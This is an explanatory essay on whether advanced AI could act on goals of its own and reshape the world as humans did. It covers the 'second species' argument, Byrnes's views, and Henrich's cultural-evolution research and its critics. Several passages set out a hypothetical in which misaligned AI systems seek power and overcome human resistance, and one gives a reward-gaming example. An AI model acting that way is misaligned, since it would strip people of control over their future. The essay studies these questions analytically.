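# Whether advanced AI could develop independent agency and reshape the world as humans have, and what that would require

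## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from human history. Over some ten thousand years, humans cleared forests for farmland, founded states and industries, worked out much of physics and landed on the moon. Nobody outside humanity set them these tasks or checked their progress. If human brains supply the abilities behind these achievements, and machines can acquire the same abilities, then machines could carry out projects on the same scale without people directing them. Some who make the argument add that these projects might serve aims no person chose, and that humanity might lose control of its future.

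Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, gave a compact version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He observed that no existing AI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. If people had the same limitation, they could handle narrow parts of running a company, but some other intelligence (Byrnes suggests angels) would have to keep intervening to assign tasks and keep the larger project on course. People build businesses and go to the moon without "the help of angels", so Byrnes argues that groups of machines with the same abilities as people would not need the help of humans.

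Richard Ngo had already made a longer argument of this kind, which he calls the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020). He argues that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually be better than people at the tasks that maintain this control, and if they do not want to obey, humanity will drop to second place. Ngo breaks this into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will end up controlling humanity's future. He claims only that there is a "significant chance" of all this happening if people make no concerted effort to prevent it.

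*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the argument by comparison with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. A machine that surpassed people in general intelligence could put humanity in the same position. It would not have to be hostile, just as a farmer in Central Africa can clear a hillside where gorillas live without having anything against them.

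*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that taking over the world takes a civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a handful of people began with nothing on the savannah and worked their way up to a technological society, while a superintelligent AI would begin with humanity's computers, factories, robots and DNA laboratories. It could also multiply far faster, since raising a person takes decades and copying a finished AI takes almost no time. They estimate that OpenAI was running around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 at any moment in August 2025, about the population of a small nation, though they put little weight on the comparison because a copy of an AI is not much like a person. The existing infrastructure would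 be a real head start, but it has owners, and an AI would first have to gain the use of it.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. For example, a single system could do a tax lawyer's work one month and a chemist's the next, learning whatever the new job required. People disagree about which systems qualify. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company said the model probably marked the onset of AGI, which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because chatbots could do things nobody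 had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who kept the idea of AGI alive when it was unfashionable, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

Byrnes has one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he reserves the term for a bundle of chips, software and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, carrying out research, learning new skills, and operating an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. The argument from human achievement requires an AI with roughly these abilities. A chatbot that can attempt almost anything a user types is general in Agüera y Arcas's sense, but it may still be unable to run a shipyard.

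*Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. It would outperform physicists at physics and generals at strategy roughly as much as a calculator outperforms a bookkeeper at long division. A calculator is not superintelligent because, as Musser explains, breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, and a calculator is superhuman at only one narrow thing.

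Most of the AI systems now in the news are *language models*. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Given the text "The capital of France is", a model produces "Paris". Predicting text well across millions of documents takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

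Much of the further training is *reinforcement learning*. The system tries something and receives a score, or reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In 2013, a program learned to play Atari video games this way, starting from random settings and with no expert play to copy.

The industry uses *AI agent* to mean a language model that someone equips with tools and leaves to carry out a task in many steps. Astra is an example when it moves between a browser, a spreadsheet and a desktop program to produce a finished report. *Agent* on its own has an older and wider meaning, which is a system that chooses actions by how well they serve some goal, as a chess program does when it picks the move most likely to win. This is *functional agency*, which an observer judges by whether a system plans, adapts and persists towards a goal,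 whatever it is made of. Some philosophers and biologists insist on *biological agency*, which depends on an organism continually making and maintaining itself, and doubt that a machine could have it.

*Autonomy* is the ability to keep working towards a goal without human direction. An AI agent that spends a night tracking down a software fault while its user sleeps has some autonomy. A system can be autonomous without choosing what to work on, as a person can. Suppose a power company sends an engineer to a remote valley for two years to build a dam. Nobody supervises her. She hires the crews, moves a road, and replaces the schedule after a flood. She has a great deal of autonomy, but the company chose the goal. If she began diverting concrete to a chapel that nobody at the company had asked for, she would be pursuing a goal of her own. In an AI system, a *goal of its own* is a goal that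 steers the system's behaviour though no person assigned or intended it.

The angels in Byrnes's analogy assign the tasks and keep the work on track. Humans manage without either kind of help. A machine might stop needing supervision while people still assigned its tasks. An AI that built a billion-dollar company unaided would show that it could work without supervision, but a person might still have told it to build the company. The analogy alone therefore supports a conclusion about autonomy, and the conclusion that machines would have their own aims needs a further argument.

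They usually add *misalignment*, a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. For instance, if a firm rewards a customer-service system for every complaint it closes, the system may learn to close complaints without resolving them. Misalignment can be that trivial, and it matters to the larger argument only when a system has enough autonomy to pursue the unintended goal for a long time and over a wide area.

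### The argument in steps

With the terms in hand, it is possible to lay the whole argument out so that a reader can see where to object.

1. Human minds are physical systems, and groups of them reshaped the planet with no outside direction.
2. Machines can come to match the abilities that made this possible.
3. Some of these machines will act on goals of their own.
4. Those goals will give the machines reason to gain power.
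5. The machines will be able to organise on a large scale, act in the physical world, and overcome human resistance or find a way round it.

If all five hold, machines will reshape the world for ends that nobody picked. The likely result for people is *disempowerment*, humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides similar ground into six premises.)

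*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, position or influence. The step about power depends on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to breed orchids can both use money, and neither can pursue its goal once someone has switched it off.

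In its most demanding form, the last step requires *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems that, with their machines and industry, could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans vanished. A weaker form would be enough for AI to disempower humans, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

### How far the human example reaches

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it. Birds were an existence proof that something heavier than air could fly. But people had seen birds for thousands of years before the first powered aeroplane flew in 1903, and anyone who took birds as a sign that aeroplanes were close would have been wrong for most of that time.

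The evidence for the argument's first step is the human record. Byrnes argues from it that the brain must contain some fairly compact general method of learning. The brain's design has to fit into the genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to change it after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet with that same design, unmodified, people went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has any direct connection to life on the African savannah. So the brain cannot depend on a separate evolved mechanism for each field, and a machine with an equivalent learning method would not need engineers to prepare it for each field either. This is a strong argument that such a method exists, but a weaker one about what a single mind can do with it, because no single mind built an industry. People drew on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that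 build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

Applying the point to machines requires a further assumption, that a computer can do whatever brains do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny this. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024) sets out their reasoning as a series of premises in order to reject it. They argue that some systems are so complex, and so sensitive to small differences in their starting conditions, that no computer can model them accurately enough to be relied on. People cope with a world full of such systems. If brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling at least some of these systems. Therefore, they conclude, brains are not computers, and people must cope through something else, a continual physical interaction with their surroundings. A companion argument applies the same reasoning to the brain itself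 to conclude that software cannot copy one.

The doubtful step is the assumption that coping with an environment requires modelling it. A self-driving car gets through traffic that nobody could predict a minute ahead because it keeps checking its surroundings and a computer corrects its course. A computational system can evidently interact with its surroundings in this way. The companion argument has a similar gap. Someone building AGI has to make something that does work comparable to a brain's, which doesn't require predicting what a particular brain will do next. Similarly, a simulated storm soon diverges from the real one but still behaves like a storm. The human example therefore makes it likely that machines can match human abilities in principle, but it doesn't prove that they can or indicate when they might.

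The example is much less helpful on goals. Evolution had already given humans hunger, fear, rivalry and curiosity before they invented farming. Ngo, who named the second species argument, writes in the conclusion to his report that human success took not only intelligence but also a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which people would have got nowhere. Human history can't show whether training would give a machine anything comparable. Ngo ranks his four claims by confidence, taking each as conditional on the ones before it. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, and next most confident that misaligned ones would gain control. He is less confident that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals at all. The angels analogy also stops helping on the question of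 goals, and Ngo grants that his own reasoning about them may rely too heavily on treating machines as if they were people.

On power and resistance, the human case shows that a more intelligent species can come to dominate the others without much difficulty. But AI developers start with advantages that gorillas never had over humans. They design the systems, can test early models and retrain those that misbehave, and own the only power supply. The machines would also have advantages that early humans lacked, including the ability to be copied and the access to existing industry that Yudkowsky and Soares stress. The gorilla comparison gives no way to weigh the developers' advantages against the machines'.

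### Language models, or something else?

The existence proof also doesn't show what kind of machine would do all this. The brain is not a language model, and Byrnes, who makes this argument, thinks language models will never manage it. He expects AGI to come from a learning method not yet discovered, similar to that of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He says he might be wrong about this. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

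Byrnes's main reason is that language models get most of their power from copying human text. Copying makes them capable very quickly, but he thinks it then leaves them near the limit of what humans have already written. People can go past that limit. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one. Byrnes says a language model trained on data containing no grammatical language will not start producing any.

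Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, makes this a more specific claim about *continual learning*, the ability to go on acquiring new ways of thinking indefinitely. What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and anything new has to go into the context window, the text the model can take in at one time. Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context window and asking it to build on them. He predicts that it would fail, because it produces each word in one pass through a fixed number of layers of calculation, and in that pass it would have to make sense of a book in which every idea depends on several others it has never met. Writing notes would not help, because the notes would be just as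 unfamiliar to the model on the next pass. A human student would also be lost at first, but her brain would change as she read, and after some weeks she would begin to understand the book.

Nobody has run the experiment, and readers who debated it with Byrnes gave decent reasons to doubt the prediction. They pointed out that a model can write explanations for its own later use, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations its early layers absorb easily. One reader cited February 2026 work by the company Sakana AI, in which a second network converts a document directly into adjustments to a model's weights, but Byrnes did not accept this as continual learning in his sense. Another suggested that continual learning might be unnecessary, because today's models already know so much that they might automate AI research without it and then find whatever was missing.

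As further evidence, Byrnes observed in the same 2026 discussion that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. A model could therefore prove a hard theorem without contradicting his position, as long as it built the proof from existing concepts. This makes the position harder to test, because people can disagree about which concepts count as new. In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) still describes the brain's learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful.

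Other prominent researchers share his view. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, denying that larger language models alone will reach human level, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, declaring a return to "the age of research". The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling, the strategy of adding computing power and data, is about to stop working. On continual learning, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which the present line of development runs on to superintelligence. They found that measurable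 progress had continued at about 65 per cent of the pace they had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75.

Even if Byrnes is right that AGI needs a new method, it might not take any longer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which the expected wait for something grows with the time already spent waiting. In its usual form, after *a* years without an event, the chance of waiting more than another *r* years is *a*/(*a* + *r*). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. Setting *a* at 9 gives even odds of a comparable invention within nine more years, and a one in four chance within three, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3), or three quarters. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the odds are even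 within sixteen years and one in four within about five. One past gap is very little data for a forecast, but the calculation shows that someone who believes language models won't lead to AGI still needs a separate argument that AGI is a long way off.

The disagreement mostly affects how much warning people would get. If language models lead to AGI, getting there will involve enormous data centres and a series of products that everyone can watch improve. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of work. He expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years", in a world much like today's. These numbers are far outside the mainstream and come from his views about how the brain computes, which he mostly defends elsewhere.

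### The quarrel with economists

An AI system that could found companies and teach itself trades would behave in most respects like labour, though factories could produce it. Many economists would object to the argument at the outset because they think of AI as equipment. Byrnes finds this habit maddening, and in his post on economics he complains that textbooks divide the world into labour, which is people, and capital, which is things like injection-moulding machines. A student who hears that AGI is not a person classes it as capital and stops asking what it might want or who would hold power over whom.

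Byrnes thinks this combination breaks the standard assumption that markets settle. Adding workers to an economy need not lower wages in the long run, because there is no fixed amount of work and people keep finding more. Manufactured products tend to get cheaper as more are made, because producers learn as they go. Both rules would apply to AGI. Its work would stay valuable as its numbers rose, while the cost of making it fell, so there would always be a reason to make more and the market would never settle. He again uses humans as the precedent, since a few thousand early humans grew into eight billion people with a world economy.

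Byrnes similarly objects to the assumption that new technology always spreads slowly. When a firm wants to use AI for industrial design, an economist expects people to spend years adapting the AI to the job. Byrnes answers that a person who wants to do industrial design works out how, without anyone having to adapt their brain to it. Skilled immigrants join an economy at once, and he expects AGI to do the same. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, picked up the comparison and applied it to the AI of the day. If the models really were like capable people, companies would be adopting them quickly, so the slow uptake suggested to Patel that the models still lacked important abilities.

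Some economists who replied to Byrnes's post agreed with him, and one said that colleagues seemed less able than random members of the public to grasp what AGI could mean. Other readers defended the profession. They said that the concept of human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, already cuts across the division he attacked. They also said that economists routinely model growth in which a market clears at today's price while supply, demand and price all keep changing. Shortages of chips and electricity, they added, could slow the feedback he describes. The strongest reply was that economists leave out AI that starts companies or stages coups because they do not expect AI to have such abilities or inclinations, not because they mistake AGI for a moulding machine. Byrnes answered that his complaint was with economists who never consider the possibility of AGI. He accepted that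 an economist could consider it and judge it unlikely, provided the economist admits to taking one side in a dispute among AI experts.

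## What made humans able to reshape the world?

Byrnes attributes farming, science and rockets to a learning method in the human brain. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about how much the abilities of individual brains explain such achievements, and the answer affects how much we should expect a single intelligent machine to do.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that individual intelligence was central to human success. He argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", living off other species by out-thinking them. Defences such as a plant's poison or an antelope's speed take many generations to evolve. A person can work out a trap or a way of cooking in a single lifetime, far too quickly for other species to adapt by evolving. Pinker also gives language and cooperation a large role, since they let people share what individuals have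 first worked out.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich (2011) attribute humans' ability to reshape the world to the "cultural niche". They argue that people learn most of their techniques from others and could not reinvent them on their own. Each generation learns what the last one knew, changes a little of it and passes it on, and after enough generations the result is beyond anything one person could have devised. Henrich makes the case at length in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call a network of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". Its inventiveness depends on how many people belong to it, how well connected they are and how differently they think. They point out that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one inventor, which is easier to explain if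 the ideas behind them were already circulating.

### Lost explorers and poisonous roots

Supporters of the cultural view often cite stories of lost explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the forest of Darien, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They ignored the advice of the Cuna, who lived there, and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke they could not make another, and their attempts at spears, weirs and canoes failed too. They fired guns to signal to each other, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the trees as the low notes of the Cuna's drums did. Some poisoned themselves with plants and a toxic toad, and most lived on palm nuts, whose acid ate away their teeth. Six had died by the time a British survey party, which had come with Cuna guides and canoes, found the rest.

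These were experienced frontiersmen with large brains and strong reasons to use them, in a forest where monkeys do well. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich told Patel about another expedition, in Australia, whose camels escaped. Feral camels still live there. Camels can smell water from far away and have guts that cope with toxic plants, whereas people rely on being taught where to find water and how to prepare food.

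Still, a starving man with a few weeks to live isn't a fair test of what intelligence can invent. Pinker's inventor would have time, food and a familiar landscape, and the Cuna's methods must have begun with someone trying something new. The experience of Strain's party shows that general intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of how people first acquired that knowledge.

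Better evidence comes from techniques that work even though their users can't explain them. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, so a sensible person might stop there, but the remaining poison builds up in the body over years. South American peoples remove it with a long series of steps. Henrich says that when the plant reached Africa without these steps, people ate it badly processed and fell ill. He suggests that the full procedure developed because families who happened to process the root more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and their neighbours copied them. Researchers similarly found that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanics of a bow but had never tried other woods and did not know why the compression of the wood mattered.

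Brains alone also don't easily explain the timing of human expansion. About 70,000 years ago, a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Near East began to spread across Eurasia, where several other kinds of human already lived. Henrich told Patel that geneticists have found no obviously large change in their DNA, and that the Neanderthals they displaced had bigger brains. He thinks the group may have spread because it was better connected and had better tools, though he says nobody knows. Most of what people have done to the planet came much later, after farming began, and differences in brains probably don't explain why some generations foraged and later ones built nuclear reactors.

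But brains do explain why humans have reactors and chimpanzees don't, since no amount of schooling will teach a chimpanzee physics. The explanations from brains and from culture also overlap, because accumulated culture may have changed the brain. Henrich and his colleagues describe a start-up problem. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and one built for learning from others is worth that energy only if the others already know something useful. They think our ancestors got past this two or three million years ago, when a changing climate, life in large groups on the ground and hands suited to tools made copying worthwhile. After that, more knowledge favoured bigger brains, which could hold more knowledge. Henrich and Muthukrishna estimate that this added 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and argue that evolution favoured these neurons more for learning and teaching than for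 solving problems on one's own.

### The Tasmania model

If a network of learners can accumulate culture, it should also be able to lose culture when it shrinks. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards. By Henrich's count, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

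Henrich's model shows how isolation could do this without anyone becoming less intelligent. Suppose *N* people have varying levels of skill at making fishing nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Copying usually loses something, so the commonest result falls short of her skill by an amount α. Results also vary, because learners guess differently, experiment and make mistakes, and β measures the spread. Henrich draws the results from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, whose long upper tail contains the few learners who end up better than their teacher. The average skill, *z*, then changes in each generation by

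Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve. Copying losses drag the average down by α. The second term pushes it up, because the best of many learners is likely to be further above average than the best of a few, and the next generation learns from that person. Setting the change to zero and solving for *N* gives the number of learners needed to keep a skill from decaying:

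*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. If the ratio is 7, the threshold is e^6.423, or about 616 learners. Each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the threshold by e, about 2.7. The table shows what happens when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a drop Henrich uses as an illustration.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
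|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.48β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich excludes children and assumes that men and women practised different crafts, which gives an *N* of 1,000, or 800 without the elderly. A population that size would slowly improve at a skill of difficulty 7 while losing one of difficulty 8. This fits the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer during the same millennia that bone tools vanished.

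Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich points in reply to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food. People there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

But nobody has measured α and β for a real craft, which Henrich hoped experiments would do. Until they do, the model shows only that isolation could destroy a skill of the right difficulty, not that bone tools or nets were that difficult.

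### The critics

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough critique of the idea that skill depends on population size. It first challenges the assumption that everyone finds and copies the single best practitioner. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. In Vaesen's simulations, the link between population and skill disappears if people copy only their parents, or only whatever most people do. If they copy at random, the link appears only for populations within a certain size range.

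Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, *p* multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold doesn't change unless *p* is exactly zero. They add that people commonly learn from their parents first and then switch to someone better if they see one, as Aka foragers in central Africa do with great hunters. This is a good answer to the claim that any learning from parents ruins the model, but it assumes that children match their parents on average, with no copying loss. If skill is also lost in copying parents, a population needs more learners than the formula gives.

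Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that a population whose skills were declining would have to settle for simpler ones. People whose nets now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 may keep using them, practise more, or trade for what they lack. Researchers also define "complexity" differently. Henrich's equation concerns skills that are hard to copy, while archaeologists often count the parts of a tool. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) tried a third definition, from the economist Herbert Simon, based on how much the parts of a thing depend on each other. Population mattered much less under that definition.

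The Tasmanian evidence may be the weakest part of Henrich's case. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, building seaworthy bark canoes and passing down many songs, dances and stories, all of which must have been harder to learn. Even their apparent abandonment of fishing is uncertain, since the old fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich and his colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it.

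Comparisons between societies give mixed evidence on whether larger populations develop more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival cause. Two supported population size as a cause and six did not. Four of those six found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. The 2024 paper *Expanding the causal menu* likewise reports that risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. One of the two supporting studies, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, shares an author with Vaesen and colleagues' critique. It examined 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. But larger societies also have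 more specialists, such as full-time blacksmiths, who can master harder techniques, so the same pattern could appear even if the theory is wrong.

Henrich and colleagues object that most of the unfavourable studies used census figures, whereas the model counts everyone who shares information. A band of fifty that meets its neighbours every year may belong to a network of thousands. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because hardly anyone has measured such networks. Henrich and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill at unfamiliar tasks. The critics responded in the same issue with *Reply to Henrich et al: the Tasmanian effect and other red herrings*, and neither side has conceded.

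Henrich and Muthukrishna also describe some evidence from industrial societies, a study by Winkler and colleagues of American patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more inventions per person, and counties with a greater variety of surnames, a rough sign of varied backgrounds, produced even more. People with the same surname patented more when they lived in more varied counties. So even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania, the people around an inventor probably make a large difference to what the inventor achieves.

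Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, like the general thesis of Henrich's book but object that he never precisely defines "cultural learning", the ability that supposedly sets humans apart. He describes it as actively seeking information from others, but young rats do that when they look for a feeding adult and eat what it is eating. He describes people's preference for copying the old, the successful and the majority, but other animals have these preferences too. Clarke and Heyes also ask why Henrich treats the human talent for learning from others as a set of instincts shaped by genes. If culture can produce canoes, it could also produce ways of learning, which children would then pick up from other people. Heyes calls these "cognitive gadgets". Engineers might have to build instincts into a machine, but a machine trained on enough human culture might acquire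 cognitive gadgets from it.

### How people came to act together

Accumulated technique explains how people came to know so much, but a railway also requires thousands of people to coordinate their work. Language was the earliest large step toward this coordination. It lets a group agree on a plan, make promises and gossip about those who break them, as well as letting one person teach another about things neither can see.

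Gossip helps enforce norms, the shared rules about what people owe each other. Norms can extend cooperation far beyond the family. Henrich told Patel that about 6,000 years ago, a population from northern Australia began to spread, eventually covering seven-eighths of the continent. It had rules that made people marry speakers of other languages, which kept the network of communities connected. It also had rituals that brought many communities together for months at a time, when they exchanged tools and taught each other.

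Groups traded goods long before farming. Trade lets people specialise, and once they do, the members of a society can together know far more than any one of them. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia a little over five thousand years ago, largely as a way of keeping accounts. Officials could then track grain and debts that nobody could have remembered, which made it practical for rulers to tax and feed people they would never meet. Henrich thinks states developed piece by piece, much as tools did, as many groups tried different ways of governing and some parts of these spread.

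Firms later gave strangers a way to pool their money in a venture that could outlive them. Science added rules about evidence. Natural philosophers in seventeenth-century London had to publish their work so that rivals could attack it, and a dream was no longer a good reason for a belief. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that institutions like science can make a group wise even when its individual members are biased and overconfident.

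Nobody planned this sequence. The first farmers weren't trying to found states, and the clerks who first used writing to count sheep weren't trying to make literature possible. Henrich's boldest example is the medieval Church, whose marriage rules broke up Europe's large kin groups into small households. He argues that this helped bring about the Industrial Revolution, which the Church could not have intended. The claim covers a thousand years of history and is even harder to test than the one about Tasmania. The sequence was also slow, with roughly six thousand years between the first farms and the first states, and another five thousand between the first writing and the first scientific journals.

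People did plan some of the changes they made to the world. NASA planned the moon landings, for instance, but it relied on mathematics and metallurgy that had built up over centuries for other reasons. Humans didn't reshape the planet by carrying out a single plan, so their history is a better precedent for a large population of machines, each working on a limited task, than for one machine with a grand design. Such a population could change the world a great deal without any person or machine intending the result.

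### One clever machine, or many

If humans were able to reshape the world mostly because of culture, an AI with a better brain than any human's might not achieve much by itself. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses this point to argue against the idea that AI will surpass humans as humans surpassed chimpanzees. Vinding attributes the gap between the two species mostly to symbolic language and to technology that builds on earlier technology, neither of which chimpanzees have. Going from nothing to something can happen only once, so an AI could improve on human physics but could not repeat the step from no physics to physics.

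Commenters on a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument. One argued that an AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge would join the existing economy rather than found its own civilisation. It would be something like a brilliant professor, or a worker who is easy to copy.

The argument works well against the idea that an isolated machine could leap ahead of everybody, but it doesn't show that people would be safe from a less dramatic threat. Groups that all had language and cumulative technology have displaced one another many times. Henrich's own example is the Inuit, who spread from Alaska to Greenland with bows, boats and dog sleds and wiped out the Dorset people. The Dorset probably once had better technology, but they had scattered and lost touch.

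Vinding's figures from chess support a similar reading. A beginner has a rating of around 300, the highest any human has reached is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The best human is thus much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, and Vinding concludes that the human range is wider than people assume. But a player rated 700 points lower than an opponent can expect to score under 2 per cent in a match, so even this smaller gap means near-certain defeat for the weaker player. Chess also has a ceiling that other activities may lack, since a perfect player can do no better than win, and may only draw against good play.

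In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes a stronger argument about the economy as a whole, which is that the ability to achieve goals depends on tools as well as thought. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Many engines and generators already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the greatest efficiency physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than two or three times. Vinding borrows the example of Intel from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design chips, and the chips go into faster computers that help design the next ones. The company has been improving itself this way for decades without explosive growth. Vinding expects that even with a million times as many programmers, hardware and energy would soon limit progress.

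But Intel's loop has always depended on human engineers, whose numbers grow slowly. Machines that could do the engineers' work would remove that limit, though they would still need factories and electricity. Vinding's argument is therefore better evidence about how fast machines could gain power than about whether they could.

The main reply is that an AI doesn't have to repeat human history. Early humans faced the start-up problem because nobody around them knew much. Training gives a language model a large part of what people have written down. Other participants in the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate argued that the limits on how people accumulate knowledge are mostly biological. People forget, sleep and die, and a good engineer can't be copied. An AI that thought much faster than people might also leave them as far behind as someone who is awake only one day a month.

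Patel told Henrich that companies often lose what made them good as people leave, and that nobody knows how to reproduce an early SpaceX. But if a firm consisted entirely of AIs, its owner could copy it a thousand times and assign each copy a different hardware problem. Patel suggested that, compared with such AIs, people would resemble the isolated Tasmanians in Henrich's theory.

Henrich agreed that AI has "great potential for expanding the collective brain", though he said he had no strong opinions on the subject. He thought a system of very similar AIs that copied perfectly might lose several sources of variety. Many human inventions began as copying mistakes. Chance meetings also matter, and he mentioned research showing that Silicon Valley firms cite each other's patents more when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad weather keep forcing societies to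 try something new. He also thought a company frozen at its best moment might be useless ten years later, but accepted that running many different versions could solve that problem.

If his equation applies to machines at all, it makes the worry more precise. Perfect copying makes α zero, so nothing decays, and β zero, so nothing improves. The number of learners enters the equation as a logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million doesn't quite double the upward push. Identical copies that do the same thing count as one learner. The 200,000 copies of GPT-5 that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to a small nation would therefore be a much smaller collective brain than a nation of that size, unless they did different things and could pool the results. Pooling results is currently harder than the phrase "copies what it learns at once" suggests, because what one copy finds out on the job usually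 stays in its context window unless somebody writes it down for the others or trains on it.

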